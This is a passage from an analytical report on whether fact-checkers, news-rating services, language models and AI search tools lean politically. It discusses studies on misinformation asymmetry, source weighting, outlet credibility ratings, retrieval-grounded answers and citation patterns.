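Defenders of the institutions argue that an unbiased fact-checker can still flag one party more often. Suppose each party's supporters make 10,000 checkable claims, and 1,000 of the first party's claims and 2,300 of the second's are false. A perfect fact-checker will flag the second party 2.3 times as often. A model trained on the verdicts will also contradict that party's supporters more often, and they will think it is biased. To flag both parties equally, the fact-checker would have to ignore 1,300 of the second party's false claims or flag some of the first party's true claims as false.

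The same reasoning can explain why an institution seems to shift politically. Contexts, a sociology magazine, cites research showing that the share of Republicans who believe in human-caused climate change fell from 53% in 2001 to 43% in 2016, while the evidence for it grew. A scientific body that said the same thing in both years would have looked further left in 2016. It might also have employed fewer Republicans, since people who reject a field's main finding seldom want to work in it. The parties' disagreement over the facts would then have partly caused the lean described in P2.

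Testing this explanation requires a way to identify falsehoods that doesn't rely on the institutions under suspicion. Mosleh, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Differences in misinformation sharing can lead to politically asymmetric sanctions*, studied 9,000 politically active Twitter users during the 2020 US presidential election. Pro-Trump users were 4.4 times as likely as pro-Biden users to have their accounts suspended, according to Slashdot's *Social Media Sanctions Hit Conservatives More, But Due to Content Sharing*. They had also shared far more links to low-quality news sites.

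An article in Reason, a libertarian magazine, raised the question of who decides what counts as misinformation. Mosleh and colleagues had used several standards to address this. One came from groups of ordinary people with equal numbers from each party, and another from Republicans only. By both standards, pro-Trump users shared more links to low-quality sites. The researchers found similar patterns in other data covering 16 countries between 2016 and 2023.

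The researchers conclude only that a neutral policy against misinformation could lead to more suspensions of conservatives. They didn't show that Twitter's policy was neutral or that it suspended these users for the links. They also judged websites instead of individual stories, and an unreliable site can publish a true story.

Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, analyzed 218,382 notes from Community Notes, a system on X in which users write corrections that appear publicly only if people who usually disagree rate them helpful. Between January 2023 and June 2024, 2.3 times as many posts by Republicans as by Democrats were flagged as misleading. According to the abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The objectivity of Community Notes?* (2025), the researchers found no meaningful surplus of Republicans among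 X's users that could explain this.

This undermines a popular argument against professional fact-checkers. Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, had both accused them of bias against Republicans and preferred notes written by users. In a statement from Wolfson College, Oxford, Mosleh said that the finding "undercuts the logic" of switching to user notes, since those notes also flagged Republicans more often than Democrats. Fact-checkers could still be biased. To find out, a researcher could give both groups the same posts and see whether the fact-checkers flag Republicans more often than the users do.

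Falsehoods aren't limited to Republicans. *Misinformation is a problem for political extremes, more so for conservatives* reports that liberals who see hardline liberal content also see more misinformation. The partisan imbalance in misinformation concerns claims that people can check and find false, so it can't explain why a researcher would call optimism about natural resources "denial", or why social psychologists study conservatives more than liberals.

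### Why a politically balanced jury is a better test

An expert jury can't settle whether experts are biased, because its members may share the bias. Suppose two Democrats must both approve a correction before it appears. Each approves 80% of the accurate corrections to Republicans' posts but only 60% of those to Democrats' posts. If they decide independently, together they will approve 64% (0.8 × 0.8) of the accurate corrections to Republicans' posts and 36% (0.6 × 0.6) of those to Democrats' posts. Republicans will seem to spread about 1.8 times as many falsehoods even if both parties spread the same number.

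If a Republican who is equally biased the other way replaces one of the Democrats, the pair approves 0.8 × 0.6 = 48% of accurate corrections, whichever party they concern. The pair misses more than half of the falsehoods, but any remaining imbalance between the parties must come from something other than the pair's bias.

This works only if the two sides are about equally biased, and there is good evidence that they are. *At Least Bias Is Bipartisan* (Ditto et al., 2018) combined many experiments on partisan bias, the tendency to judge the same information more favourably when it suits one's own side. The bias, measured as a correlation, averaged 0.235 for liberals and 0.255 for conservatives, which is no meaningful difference.

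Having only Republicans rate the sites is an even tougher test of the claim that conservatives share worse sources. If they are biased, they should favour the sites their own side shares. When they still rate those sites as less trustworthy than the ones liberals share, liberal bias among the raters can't be the reason.

However, the balanced pair can judge only the corrections that users write. Suppose each party's supporters publish 1,000 false posts, but users write corrections for 460 of the Republican posts and 200 of the Democratic ones. The pair approves 48% of each, or about 221 and 96, so the ratio is again 2.3 to 1. This could happen on X, because users choose which posts to correct. If they mostly correct their political opponents, and more of the people writing corrections are Democrats, Republicans will receive more corrections.

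Differences in how much people post could have a similar effect. Even with equal numbers of users, one party's supporters may write more about politics and so make more false claims without being less accurate. Researchers could address this directly by drawing posts at random from each party's supporters and having a balanced jury judge all of them.

Mosleh and colleagues' study of news sites is less exposed to this problem because the juries rated sites from a list instead of choosing which posts to challenge, though somebody still had to make the list. Since the two studies have different weaknesses and agree on the direction, American conservatives probably shared more misinformation in these years, though the exact ratio is much less certain.

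### A withdrawn fact-check and the "unskewed" polls

Institutions' verdicts on the origin of COVID-19 show how an overconfident label can look like bias. In September 2020, the fact-checking site PolitiFact gave its lowest rating, "Pants on Fire", to a claim that the virus was man-made. It withdrew the verdict in May 2021, explaining that its sources had included researchers who said nobody could have manipulated the virus, and that their assertion was now "more widely disputed". The same month, Facebook stopped removing posts that said the virus was man-made.

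Both had learned that they couldn't be so sure the claim was false, but not that it was true. A label such as NotEnoughInfo would have been better from the start. A model trained on the 2020 verdict would have been too confident that the claim was false, which suited Democrats because Republicans were more inclined to suspect a laboratory.

P3 predicts that, but it would also happen if fact-checkers of any party relied on virologists who were too certain. To tell these explanations apart, a critic could compare the share of verdicts against each side that fact-checkers later withdraw. If politics makes them careless, they should withdraw a larger share of the verdicts that suited their own views.

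Critics who allege bias can also be wrong. Before the 2012 US presidential election, some Republicans complained that pollsters were interviewing too many Democrats. A blogger, Dean Chambers, adjusted the polls to include more Republicans and published the results on a website called UnSkewed Polls, which showed Mitt Romney ahead of Barack Obama. But the pollsters had found more Democrats because more of the voters were Democrats, and Obama won by about four points, a bigger lead than most polling averages had given him.

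Pollsters' critics would have had a better case in 2020, when national polls overstated Joe Biden's lead by about four points.

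## Giving more weight to reliable sources

Averaging more polls would not have fixed the 2020 polling error, because the pollsters tended to miss in the same direction. Some trusted sources deserve more influence than others, but a developer who combines them has a similar problem, because their agreement is weak evidence that they are right if they all make the same mistakes.

A source's weight is how far its assertion moves a model's confidence in a claim. Suppose a source gives the right answer a fraction r of the time, whether the claim is true or false. When it asserts the claim, a careful reasoner multiplies the odds that the claim is true by r / (1 − r). A source that is right 80% of the time multiplies the odds by 4, one that is right 95% of the time multiplies them by 19, and a coin toss leaves them unchanged. One 95% source therefore counts for slightly more than two independent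 80% sources, which together multiply the odds by 16.

Language models learn something like these numbers during training, from the texts that appear most often and the answers that developers reward, though they don't store them in a table. The formula still shows what good weights would look like, but someone has to estimate r to use it.

### How an outsider can choose between experts

In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asked how a novice can reasonably decide which of two disagreeing experts to believe. He listed five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, the views of other experts, appraisals of the two experts (including their credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records.

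The arguments are hard to use, because a novice usually can't tell whether the premises are true. A novice may notice that one expert answers every objection and the other doesn't, though a well-coached debater can give the same impression. An expert's interests are easier to check. In research on new cancer drugs, 38% of studies funded by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies.

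Goldman considered a bias across a whole discipline more serious than a financial interest, because it is harder for outsiders to see. If everyone in a field has the same bias, consulting more people in the field won't reveal it. Checking their credentials won't either, because other members of the field awarded them. A developer who worries about P2 faces the same problem.

Alvin Goldman thought track records might be the best evidence of which experts to trust, although using them looks circular, because a novice who can't judge an expert's current answer presumably couldn't judge the earlier ones either. His solution is that some claims become easy to check later. Few people today can work out whether there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there that day will know. An astronomer who keeps getting such predictions right earns trust in predictions that nobody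 can check yet.

*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* argues for giving up Goldman's problem but agrees that novices have little hope of answering the experts' question themselves. Developers are novices on most subjects their models cover.

### What agreement is worth

Suppose a claim starts with a 50% chance of being true, and five sources, each right 80% of the time, all support it. If their mistakes are independent, the odds that it is true are 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 1,024 to 1, or about 99.9%. If four of the sources copy the fifth, they add no evidence, so the odds are only 4 to 1, or 80%.

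| How the five sources are related | Confidence in the claim |
|---|---|
| They make independent mistakes | 99.9% |
| Three reprint the same news agency report | 98.5% |
| They share an outlook that misleads them all on 10% of questions | 83% |
| Four copy the fifth | 80% |

If three of the five sources are newspapers reprinting the same agency report, the five count as three independent sources, and the odds are 64 to 1. That is still strong evidence, so some copying does little harm.

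A shared outlook can be much worse, even if no source copies another. Suppose it misleads all five sources at once on 10% of questions. For each source to be right 80% of the time overall, it must be right on about 89% of the other questions. If the claim is true, all five will say so about half the time (0.9 × 0.89⁵). If it is false, all five will still call it true about 10% of the time, nearly always because the outlook misled them. The odds are therefore only about 5 to 1.

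Goldman proved the general point with probabilities. Once a novice knows that expert X believes a claim, learning that expert Y agrees multiplies the odds by

P(Y agrees, given that X believes the claim and it is true) / P(Y agrees, given that X believes the claim and it is false)

A guru's blind follower agrees whether the guru is right or wrong, so both probabilities are 1 and the odds don't change. The odds also stay the same if the follower copies the guru only 40% of the time, as long as that rate doesn't depend on whether the guru is right. Y's agreement adds evidence only if Y might have caught X's mistake. A reporter who phones the police to check a news agency's story adds evidence, even if the reporter then prints the same facts.

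Sources don't have to be fully independent, then, because agreement that comes from shared training is a problem only when it reflects shared mistakes. Chemists agree about the boiling point of ethanol partly because they read the same textbooks, which are correct.

Coady replies in *When experts disagree* that Goldman's principle is not true in general and that Goldman's formal argument for it depends on an illegitimate assumption. Copying can be informative if the copier chose carefully whom to copy. For instance, a newspaper that pays for a news agency's reports has presumably judged the agency to be reliable. But that judgment is evidence about the agency's reports in general, so a developer who already knows the agency's record learns little from seeing one report reprinted.

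Wright (2024), in *The Value of Independence between Experts*, argues that independence alone doesn't make a group reliable. Ten identical experts who decide independently are like one person checking the same evidence ten times. A range of relevant skills and perspectives helps because someone in the group is then more likely to see what is wrong with a bad hypothesis. Experts with different knowledge can even do better by talking to each other, since together they may rule out alternatives that none of them could rule out alone.

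This matters for P2 because trusted institutions are often organisationally independent. A university, a newspaper and a fact-checking group may have different owners and never coordinate, but still hire graduates with similar politics. Their agreement on political subjects such as immigration or policing may then deserve less weight than their number suggests.

### How news outlets get their scores

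Researchers and developers can use other organisations' ratings to estimate the reliability of thousands of websites. NewsGuard, an American company, scores news sites out of 100 on nine criteria, including whether a site repeatedly publishes falsehoods, corrects its errors, separates news from opinion and discloses its owner. Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC) rates outlets' factual accuracy, credibility and political bias.

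*High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets* (Lin, Lasser and colleagues, 2023) compared six sets of expert ratings covering 11,520 sites. Correlations between pairs of sets ranged from 0.32 to 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The researchers estimated missing ratings statistically and published a combined scale from 0 to 1, leaving out NewsGuard's scores because they weren't allowed to include them. Reuters scored 1.00, the *New York Times* 0.86, Fox News 0.53, Breitbart 0.30 and the conspiracy site Infowars 0.05.

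The raters sometimes disagree sharply about a site. On the same kind of scale, MBFC gave the left-wing site Common Dreams 0.75, while a group of professional fact-checkers gave it 0.03. A developer using MBFC's ratings would give the site's articles considerable weight, while one using the fact-checkers' ratings would nearly ignore them.

Lin, Lasser and colleagues suggest that the general agreement may reflect real differences in journalistic standards. The raters used different criteria, which makes this more plausible by Goldman's test. But the researchers point out that combining the ratings doesn't remove biases common to all six.

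An older idea was to score each site by the accuracy of its facts instead of using raters. In 2015, Xin Luna Dong and colleagues at Google described a program that extracted simple facts from web pages, such as a person's nationality. It counted a fact as more probable if accurate sites asserted it, and a site as more accurate if its facts were probable, then repeated both steps until the estimates settled. The team applied it to 2.8 billion facts from 119 million pages. Sites that copied the same error could still raise one another's scores, but the scores didn't depend on anybody's opinion of the site.

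A more recent system judges whole articles and reintroduces opinion. For *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?*, Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi (2026) collected 25,141 articles from 300 sites. A language model compared each article with Google search results and marked it factual, mixed or misleading. The system gave more weight to recent articles, because a site's standards can change, and predicted MBFC's five-level factuality rating of the site. It was right 95% of the time, compared with 90% when it treated old and new articles alike.

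For the overall credibility score, the language model also judged whether each article was politically neutral or biased, and the researchers treated bias on either side as a sign of lower credibility. This may help to predict MBFC's ratings, but it mixes accuracy with neutrality. An opinion magazine that gets every fact right can score lower than an equally accurate but bland site because it has opinions. A developer who uses the score as an estimate of r will then believe the bland site more often.

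### From checkable facts to contested judgements

*Profiling News Media for Factuality and Bias Using LLMs* (2025) argues for rating whole outlets because, when there is too little information to check a new claim easily, one can assess the outlet that published it. This is how Goldman uses track records, and it is reasonable for factual claims, since a newspaper that has reported hundreds of earthquakes accurately is probably right about a new one.

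A value leaning can enter when the developer extends trust based on one kind of claim to another kind. Suppose a newspaper has been right about 95% of the vote counts, court rulings and casualty figures that anyone later checked, so the developer multiplies the odds of its claims by 19. The newspaper then reports that a new asylum policy is cruel. A model that starts at 50% confidence and applies the same weight will become 95% confident that the policy is cruel, although the weight is based only on claims about numbers and events.

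Goldman's argument doesn't support this extension. People can check the eclipse prediction in 2130 by looking, but no such observation will show that the policy was cruel. Evidence may accumulate about how asylum seekers fared, and the newspaper's record could justify trusting its reports of that, but the record can't show how much each person's suffering should count.

The same problem affects some purely factual claims. A newspaper that reports vote counts accurately may be less reliable on whether immigration reduces support for welfare, since reporters have more freedom there to choose among studies. A single score for an outlet doesn't capture this difference. Lin, Lasser and colleagues note that the *New York Times* can be fairly left-leaning while remaining accurate, and that low-rated sites often reprint Associated Press stories. A model that relies on outlet scores could therefore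 give too much weight to a *Times* columnist and too little to an accurate agency report on a low-rated site.

So even if the ratings contain no errors, the weak form of P3 can be true and P4 can follow. It is enough for the developer to treat an outlet as reliable in general, rather than treating reliability as its record on one kind of claim.

### The dispute over NewsGuard

Ratings could also affect chatbots directly. NewsGuard licenses its ratings to technology companies, including Microsoft, and a chatbot that searches the web can receive a site's score along with its text, which could prevent obvious mistakes. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reported that ten leading AI tools repeated false claims about the news 35% of the time in August 2025, up from 18% in August 2024. NewsGuard has a financial interest in such findings because it sells a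 remedy, but they may still be correct.

Conservative critics regard the ratings as biased and point out that left-leaning outlets get higher scores on average. In November 2024 Brendan Carr, who soon became chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, wrote to the heads of Alphabet, Apple, Meta and Microsoft, accusing NewsGuard of helping to censor conservative outlets. If a chatbot draws more on high-scoring sites, its users will see fewer conservative sources and probably won't know why.

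NewsGuard replies that its criteria are apolitical, that it contacts publishers before criticising them, and that some conservative sites score higher than their liberal competitors. One of its two founders, Gordon Crovitz, is a former publisher of the *Wall Street Journal*.

As with fact-checkers' verdicts, a difference in averages can't settle this. Other expert raters also tend to score left-leaning American outlets higher, but they don't simply mark down right-leaning ones. On the combined scale, which excludes NewsGuard, the left-wing sites Daily Kos (0.41) and Raw Story (0.46) both scored below Fox News.

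Ordinary people's ratings provide better evidence. In an experiment by Pennycook and Rand, participants' ratings of news sources varied with their politics, but the combined ratings from both sides correlated strongly with experts' ratings. This makes it unlikely that expert ratings mostly reflect political prejudice.

A strong correlation is less reassuring about outlets in the middle of the scale, because it can come mainly from the easy task of telling Reuters from Infowars. Critics mostly complain about closer cases. In 2022, for example, NewsGuard gave Fox News 57 points, just below the 60 at which it considers a site generally credible. It is easy to verify whether a site names its owner, but deciding whether it gathers and presents information responsibly takes judgement, and a difference of a few points can move an outlet across the threshold.

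NewsGuard could test itself by giving its analysts articles without the outlets' names, with the political sides reversed in half of them. If the analysts were equally strict with both versions, the critics would have a much weaker case.

### How models rate news outlets

A chatbot absorbs opinions about news outlets from its training text, even if nobody gives it a list of ratings. In an updated version of *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings* (2023), Yang and Menczer asked nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta to rate the credibility of 7,523 sites from 0 to 1, given only each site's web address. The models' ratings correlated at 0.79 with one another on average, but at only 0.50 with the combined ratings of human experts.

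By Goldman's reasoning, the models' agreement is not much evidence that they are right. Yang and Menczer suspect that the companies trained the models on many of the same descriptions of news outlets. The models also made some of the same mistakes. For example, five of the nine confused the website of the American Lyme Disease Foundation with that of the Animal Legal Defense Fund, because both use the initials ALDF.

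To measure political bias, the researchers subtracted the experts' rating from each model's rating for 2,683 sites shared mostly by Democrats or mostly by Republicans. Seven of the nine models overrated left-leaning sites relative to right-leaning ones by a statistically significant margin. Since the experts already tended to rate left-leaning sites higher, this bias is on top of any the experts may have, so the models can't have got all of it by copying expert ratings. Some of it probably came from the way people write about these outlets across the web.

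Yang and Menczer also told the models to identify as a Democrat, a Republican or an independent. The independent role reduced the bias and brought the ratings closer to the experts', so in this case the less biased ratings were also more accurate. That finding depends on the quality of the expert ratings, which served as the standard of accuracy.

In *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (2025), Loru, Nudo and colleagues gave six models homepage text from 2,286 news outlets and had them classify each outlet as reliable or unreliable. The models flagged 85% to 97% of the outlets that NewsGuard considers unreliable, but two of them, GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Maverick, also flagged about a third of the outlets it considers reliable. The models' agreement with MBFC often exceeded 90% for outlets of low or high credibility, but was lower for those of medium credibility.

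When the researchers compared equal numbers of outlets from each side, the models wrongly rejected reliable right-leaning outlets more often than reliable centrist or left-leaning ones. The models often gave words such as "trump", "biden" and "deep state" as reasons for judging an outlet unreliable.

Loru and colleagues suggest that the models overgeneralise because extreme right-wing language often appears with misinformation in the training text. They don't think this shows a partisan preference. Invented numbers can illustrate how this could work. Suppose 40% of right-leaning sites and 15% of left-leaning ones are unreliable, and a model is assessing sites with a kind of homepage that is twice as common among unreliable sites as among reliable ones. The odds that the right-leaning site is unreliable are (0.40 / 0.60) × 2, which gives a probability of 57%. For the left-leaning site, the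 odds are (0.15 / 0.85) × 2, which gives 26%, so the model rejects the right-leaning site and accepts the left-leaning one.

Using an outlet's politics to judge its reliability could make the model more accurate overall. But careful conservative outlets would lose credibility because of careless ones, and careless liberal outlets would gain some from careful ones. The harm to a reliable conservative newspaper is much the same even if the model had no political motive. The remedy is better evidence about each outlet, because a model that had read and checked a hundred of an outlet's articles would hardly need to consider its politics.

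It isn't clear how much the models used the evidence they had, because they apparently relied largely on what they already associated with the outlets' names. When Loru and colleagues gave Google's Gemini only web addresses, its score for matching NewsGuard's verdicts fell from 0.86 to 0.78, where 1 is perfect. GPT-4o mini's fell only from 0.79 to 0.77.

### The same words from a different speaker

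The clearest way to isolate the effect of a source is to keep the text the same and change only its supposed author. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) had four models write 4,800 statements on 24 topics, including lockdowns, the war in Ukraine and Taiwan's sovereignty. Each model then rated its agreement with every statement under ten conditions, for a total of 192,000 ratings. The statement had no named author in one condition, and was attributed to a person, someone from a particular country, or an AI model in the others.

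When no author was named, the models' average agreement was generally above 90%. It fell when the supposed author was "a person from China". The drop was largest for the Chinese model, DeepSeek Reasoner, at about 6 percentage points overall and 24 on international politics. Agreement on international politics fell by 14 points for Grok 2 and by under 3 for OpenAI's o3-mini.

Part of this comes from political expectations about what a speaker should say and has little to do with reliability. When DeepSeek was told that a statement supporting Taiwan's independence came from "a person", its agreement was 85%. When the supposed author was from China, its agreement fell to 0%, and its explanation was that a Chinese person should support the One-China principle. A general distrust of Chinese people wouldn't explain this, because on the war in Gaza DeepSeek agreed slightly more with supposedly Chinese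 authors and slightly less with supposedly American ones.

The experiment shows that a label can change a model's response to the same words, sometimes drastically. The models rated their agreement with political statements, many of which included value judgements, so the experiment doesn't show how labels affect judgements of truth. It also doesn't show which stage of training caused the effect.

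AlDahoul and Zaki (2026), in *From Leniency to Suspicion*, addressed both gaps, though for jobs instead of nationalities. They took claims that PolitiFact had rated and attached each one to made-up social media profiles. A claim about Connecticut's slot machines, for instance, might come from a line cook or an accountant. They compared six model families before and after the training that turns a base model into an assistant.

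Only one training recipe, the openly published Tülu-3, made models more likely to doubt people with lower-status jobs. The effect was under one percentage point but appeared repeatedly on new claims. The same base model, Llama 3.1 70B, showed the effect after training with Tülu-3 but not after Meta's own training, so the recipe was responsible.

To find out what had changed, the researchers examined the internal activity of OLMo-2 32B, which was also trained with a version of the recipe. The model could identify the poster's job almost perfectly at every stage, so training hadn't made it notice jobs more. But a lower-status job pushed the base model slightly towards answering "true", and after training on example conversations, it pushed the model slightly towards "false". In the model's final verdicts, this change mostly removed an earlier leniency towards lower-status posters.

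This is direct evidence that training can change how much a model trusts a speaker, even on claims that have nothing to do with that speaker. The effect was tiny, though, and it didn't carry over to commercial systems. In October 2026, AlDahoul and Zaki tested seven deployed models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and none doubted lower-status posters more than higher-status ones. All seven became more suspicious of posters with two earlier false posts, which is a sensible use of a track record.

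The null result doesn't cover political claims, because the study was about jobs and varied a poster's party only on politically neutral claims. AlDahoul and Zaki cite earlier work in which deployed assistants rated posts by Republicans as less accurate, but those were real posts, and some may have been less accurate. To tell whether party itself affects the ratings, a researcher would have to give the models the same political claims with the party labels swapped.

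## Answers grounded in retrieved documents

Many chatbots now search for documents about a question and base their answers on what they find, rather than relying only on what they learned in training. This method is called retrieval grounding. Patrick Lewis and colleagues introduced it in 2020 as retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). OpenAI then trained WebGPT (2021), and DeepMind trained GopherCite (2022), to look up web pages and support their answers with quotations.

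Retrieved documents can pass on a source's leaning more directly than training does. A slanted document can affect an answer as soon as the model reads it, even if the model picked up none of that leaning in training. The effect is also easier to undo, because a developer can change the documents without retraining the model.

### From question to citation

Suppose a user asks whether raising the minimum wage costs young people jobs. The system first turns the question into search queries. A search for "minimum wage job losses" will find different pages than one for "minimum wage benefits for young workers". According to research reviewed in *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (2025), people's queries differ in political slant, and so do the results they get. AI search tools often split a question into several narrower queries, so the model chooses some of the wording itself.

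A search engine then ranks the pages. *Social and Political Framing in Search Engine Results* (2025) found that Google and DuckDuckGo favoured centrist and left-leaning outlets, while Bing returned more right-leaning ones. All three mostly returned outlets with high ratings for factual accuracy. Two chatbots built on the same model could therefore retrieve different material if their developers chose different search engines.

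Next, the system picks the passages that best match the question, usually by comparing numerical representations of their meaning. A passage can match well whichever side it supports, so the top five may all support the same side.

The model then writes an answer from these passages. It has to compress several pages into a few paragraphs, so it keeps some facts and drops others, and it may copy a loaded word along with the facts.

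Finally, the tool shows its citations, which help a reader check the answer. They may omit some of what the model read, and some answers have none. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025) found in *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* that 82% of Grok's answers and 38% of Gemini's cited no website.

### Faithful answers and true answers

An answer is faithful if the retrieved documents support everything in it, whether or not it is true. Suppose a model retrieves only the CDC's revised page on vaccines and autism. An answer that the question is still open would be faithful to the page but false. The true answer, that vaccines don't cause autism, would be unfaithful because nothing on the page supports it. A developer who rewards only faithfulness will train the model to give the false answer.

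Even when every document is accurate, a faithful answer leaves out whatever the documents leave out. Suppose there are 20 relevant facts about a minimum-wage rise, ten about higher pay and ten about lost jobs, and the retrieved pages contain nine of the facts about pay but only three of those about jobs. If a model picks eight facts from these pages at random, it will include six about pay and two about jobs on average. If it instead picks facts for balance, it can include all three about jobs, but it can't include the other seven without going beyond its documents.

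Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Factual Yet One-Sided*, make the same point about opinions. The more closely a model follows its documents on a controversial question, the more likely it is to reproduce their balance of opinion. Standard tests of faithfulness don't detect this, because a model can score well by accurately restating one-sided documents. Telling the model to be neutral only partly helps, because the instruction doesn't supply evidence from the missing side.

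Yang and colleagues' remedy is to balance the documents the model reads. A small classifier sorts the search results by position, and the system gives the model two that support the proposal, two that oppose it and one that is neutral, with an instruction to avoid bias. They tested this on 210 controversial questions, using document collections they had deliberately skewed. On a scale from −1 (every answer opposes) to +1 (every answer supports), the method moved the average answer 0.11 to 0.35 closer to zero.

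The same quota would create false balance on a settled factual question. A parent asking about autism would get an answer based on two documents that blame vaccines and two that don't. Yang and colleagues intend the method only for questions where no single answer is accepted and evidence supports several positions, so someone still has to decide which questions qualify. The system also can't fill its quota if the search finds nothing from one side.

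### Three articles and one answer

A model that reads all sides might be able to balance them itself. Lai, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can RAG-Based QA Stay Neutral?* with PoliFrameQA, their set of 1,907 questions about American political news. They paired each question with a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning article about the same story from AllSides, a company that groups news coverage this way. They kept a question only if each article alone contained enough to answer it.

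One question was how Dan Bishop's ties to President Trump influenced his victory in a North Carolina special election. The centrist article focused on the ballot-harvesting scandal that had forced a new vote. NBC's article noted that one candidate had in effect been running for over two years, and Fox's described Trump's rally for Bishop. A model given all three articles wrote that the rally had energised Republicans and helped Bishop win narrowly.

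To find out what each side contributed, the researchers had GPT-4o mini answer every question using one article at a time, then split the answers into about 71,400 atomic facts. About 47,000 appeared in answers from more than one side. Of the facts that only one side mentioned, they classed about 19,200 as neutral and 5,200 as slanted. A fact counted as slanted if including it could sway a reader's view of the story, even if it was true.

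Five people judged a sample of 594 facts, and an automated system built to predict such judgements labelled the full set. The five agreed only moderately (0.46, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), so the labels are rough.

The researchers then gave each model all three articles and measured its answer in three ways:

- Coverage = unslanted facts in the answer / unslanted facts available
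- Bias ratio = slanted facts in the answer / all facts in the answer
- Selective bias, for each side = that side's slanted facts in the answer / that side's slanted facts available

Coverage matters because a model can lower its bias ratio by writing less. Among the five small models in the main test, GPT-4o mini covered the most unslanted facts, 59%, but also had the highest bias ratio. Meta's Llama 2 had the lowest bias ratio, 7.6%, but covered only 48% of those facts.

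Llama 2 reproduced 55% of the left's slanted facts, 57% of the centre's and 60% of the right's. It included them at least as often as the unslanted ones, so it did nothing to filter them out. Newer and larger models were no better. On a sample of 500 questions, eight models released between 2023 and 2025 reproduced 41% to 66% of each side's slanted facts. In both model families tested, the larger model reproduced more from every side than the smaller one. All eight are much weaker than today's leading models, which might filter out more slanted facts.

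This is good evidence that models carry slanted facts from their documents into their answers. The evidence that they favour one side is much weaker, although Lai and colleagues stress that claim in their title and conclusions. The four models other than GPT-4o mini, which had written the reference answers, reproduced the right's slanted facts 0.9 to 3.1 percentage points more often than the centre's. None of these gaps was statistically significant. All four were in the same direction, but that would happen by chance one time in eight even if the models were independent.

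The difference between left and centre ranged from −1.3 to +4.1 points. When the researchers had three models answer 100 questions again, the figure for a single side varied by as much as 7 points. Several newer models reproduced the centre's slanted facts most often. This test is too noisy to show which side models favour, if any.

Lai and colleagues also tried three ways to reduce the slant. They explained left, centre and right reporting to the models and asked for balance, briefly told them to be neutral, or retrained them on pairs of answers in which the less slanted one counted as better. The table compares the first method with the most drastic form of retraining.

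| Model and remedy | Unslanted facts covered | Slanted share of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, no remedy | 45% | 7.9% |
| Llama 2, explanation | 44% | 7.0% |
| Llama 2, retraining | 23% | 2.6% |
| Qwen2, no remedy | 54% | 10.0% |
| Qwen2, explanation | 45% | 7.1% |
| Qwen2, retraining | 21% | 2.4% |

Retraining removed most of the slant, but Llama 2's answers also lost about half of their useful information, and Qwen2's lost more than half. A user who wanted to know what happened in North Carolina would get a more neutral answer mainly because it contained less information. The researchers also report that the retrained models reproduced a larger share of each side's slanted facts than before. This seems to conflict with the table, because a shorter answer with a smaller slanted share must contain fewer slanted facts.

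### Which outlets AI search tools cite

PoliFrameQA supplies one article from each side, whereas real search tools choose their own sources. In the summer of 2025, Zhang and colleagues sent 55,936 queries to six AI search tools and to Google and Bing. The AI tools cited an average of 4.3 pages per answer, compared with 10.3 on a page of ordinary search results, so each choice of source mattered more.

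The researchers scored the cited sites with MBFC's ratings, which run from −10 for the far left to +10 for the far right. The cited sites averaged left of zero for all eight services, and 6.4% of the sites that Gemini cited were further left than −5. Grok's citations averaged exactly zero in only 16% of its answers, the lowest share of any AI tool. This is a strict measure, because an answer that cites one very slightly left-leaning site doesn't meet it.

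Bing scored highest on credibility and Gemini lowest, with most of the AI tools between Bing and Google. But this result depends heavily on the rating of Wikipedia, which accounted for about a third of all the rated citations and 41% of Gemini's. Its credibility score was just below the middle of the scale, and someone who rated Wikipedia higher would rank the tools differently.

Aral, Li and Zuo (2026), in *The Rise of AI Search*, seem at first to have found the opposite political lean. They ran the same searches in 2024 and 2025, eventually covering 243 countries. They compared the ordinary Google results with AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above them. The summaries cited fewer left-leaning sources and more centrist and right-leaning ones. They also cited more low-credibility sources, a category that included MBFC's medium ratings.

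Both findings can be true because Zhang and colleagues measured distance from the centre of MBFC's scale, while Aral and colleagues compared the summaries with Google's ordinary results. For example, if 50% of ordinary results and 45% of AI citations were left-leaning, with most of the rest centrist, the AI tool would lean left, but less than the search engine.

Neither study reveals much about political answers. Many of the queries were about subjects such as entertainment, sport or technology, and MBFC had rated only about a fifth of the sites in Aral and colleagues' results. The ratings also apply to whole outlets, so they can't show whether a cited article was slanted or what the model took from it.

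In September 2026, NewsGuard analysts published an election audit in Politico of 168 answers from seven chatbots. The prompts involved six left-leaning and six right-leaning websites that look like local newspapers but have ties to political groups. According to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026), 48.2% of the answers cited at least one such site, with rates ranging from 29.2% for Grok to 70.8% for ChatGPT. Only one of the 168 answers described a cited site as partisan.

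Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of the answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%. NewsGuard noted that the progressive networks had published much more often in that period, which could produce the gap even if the chatbots had no preference. Because the prompts involved twelve chosen sites, the combined 48.2% isn't an estimate of how often chatbots cite such sites in ordinary election answers.

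NewsGuard gains from such findings because it sells its ratings, including through a $4.95-a-month browser extension that displays them inside ChatGPT and Gemini. But NPR found the same problem in October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026) recounts that ChatGPT cited a network of fake local news sites in 19 responses about competitive House races, about half of those tested. When asked which candidates in one Michigan district cared about affordability, ChatGPT put the Democrat first and linked to the *Kalamazoo Beacon*, a site whose 16 stories were all about him.

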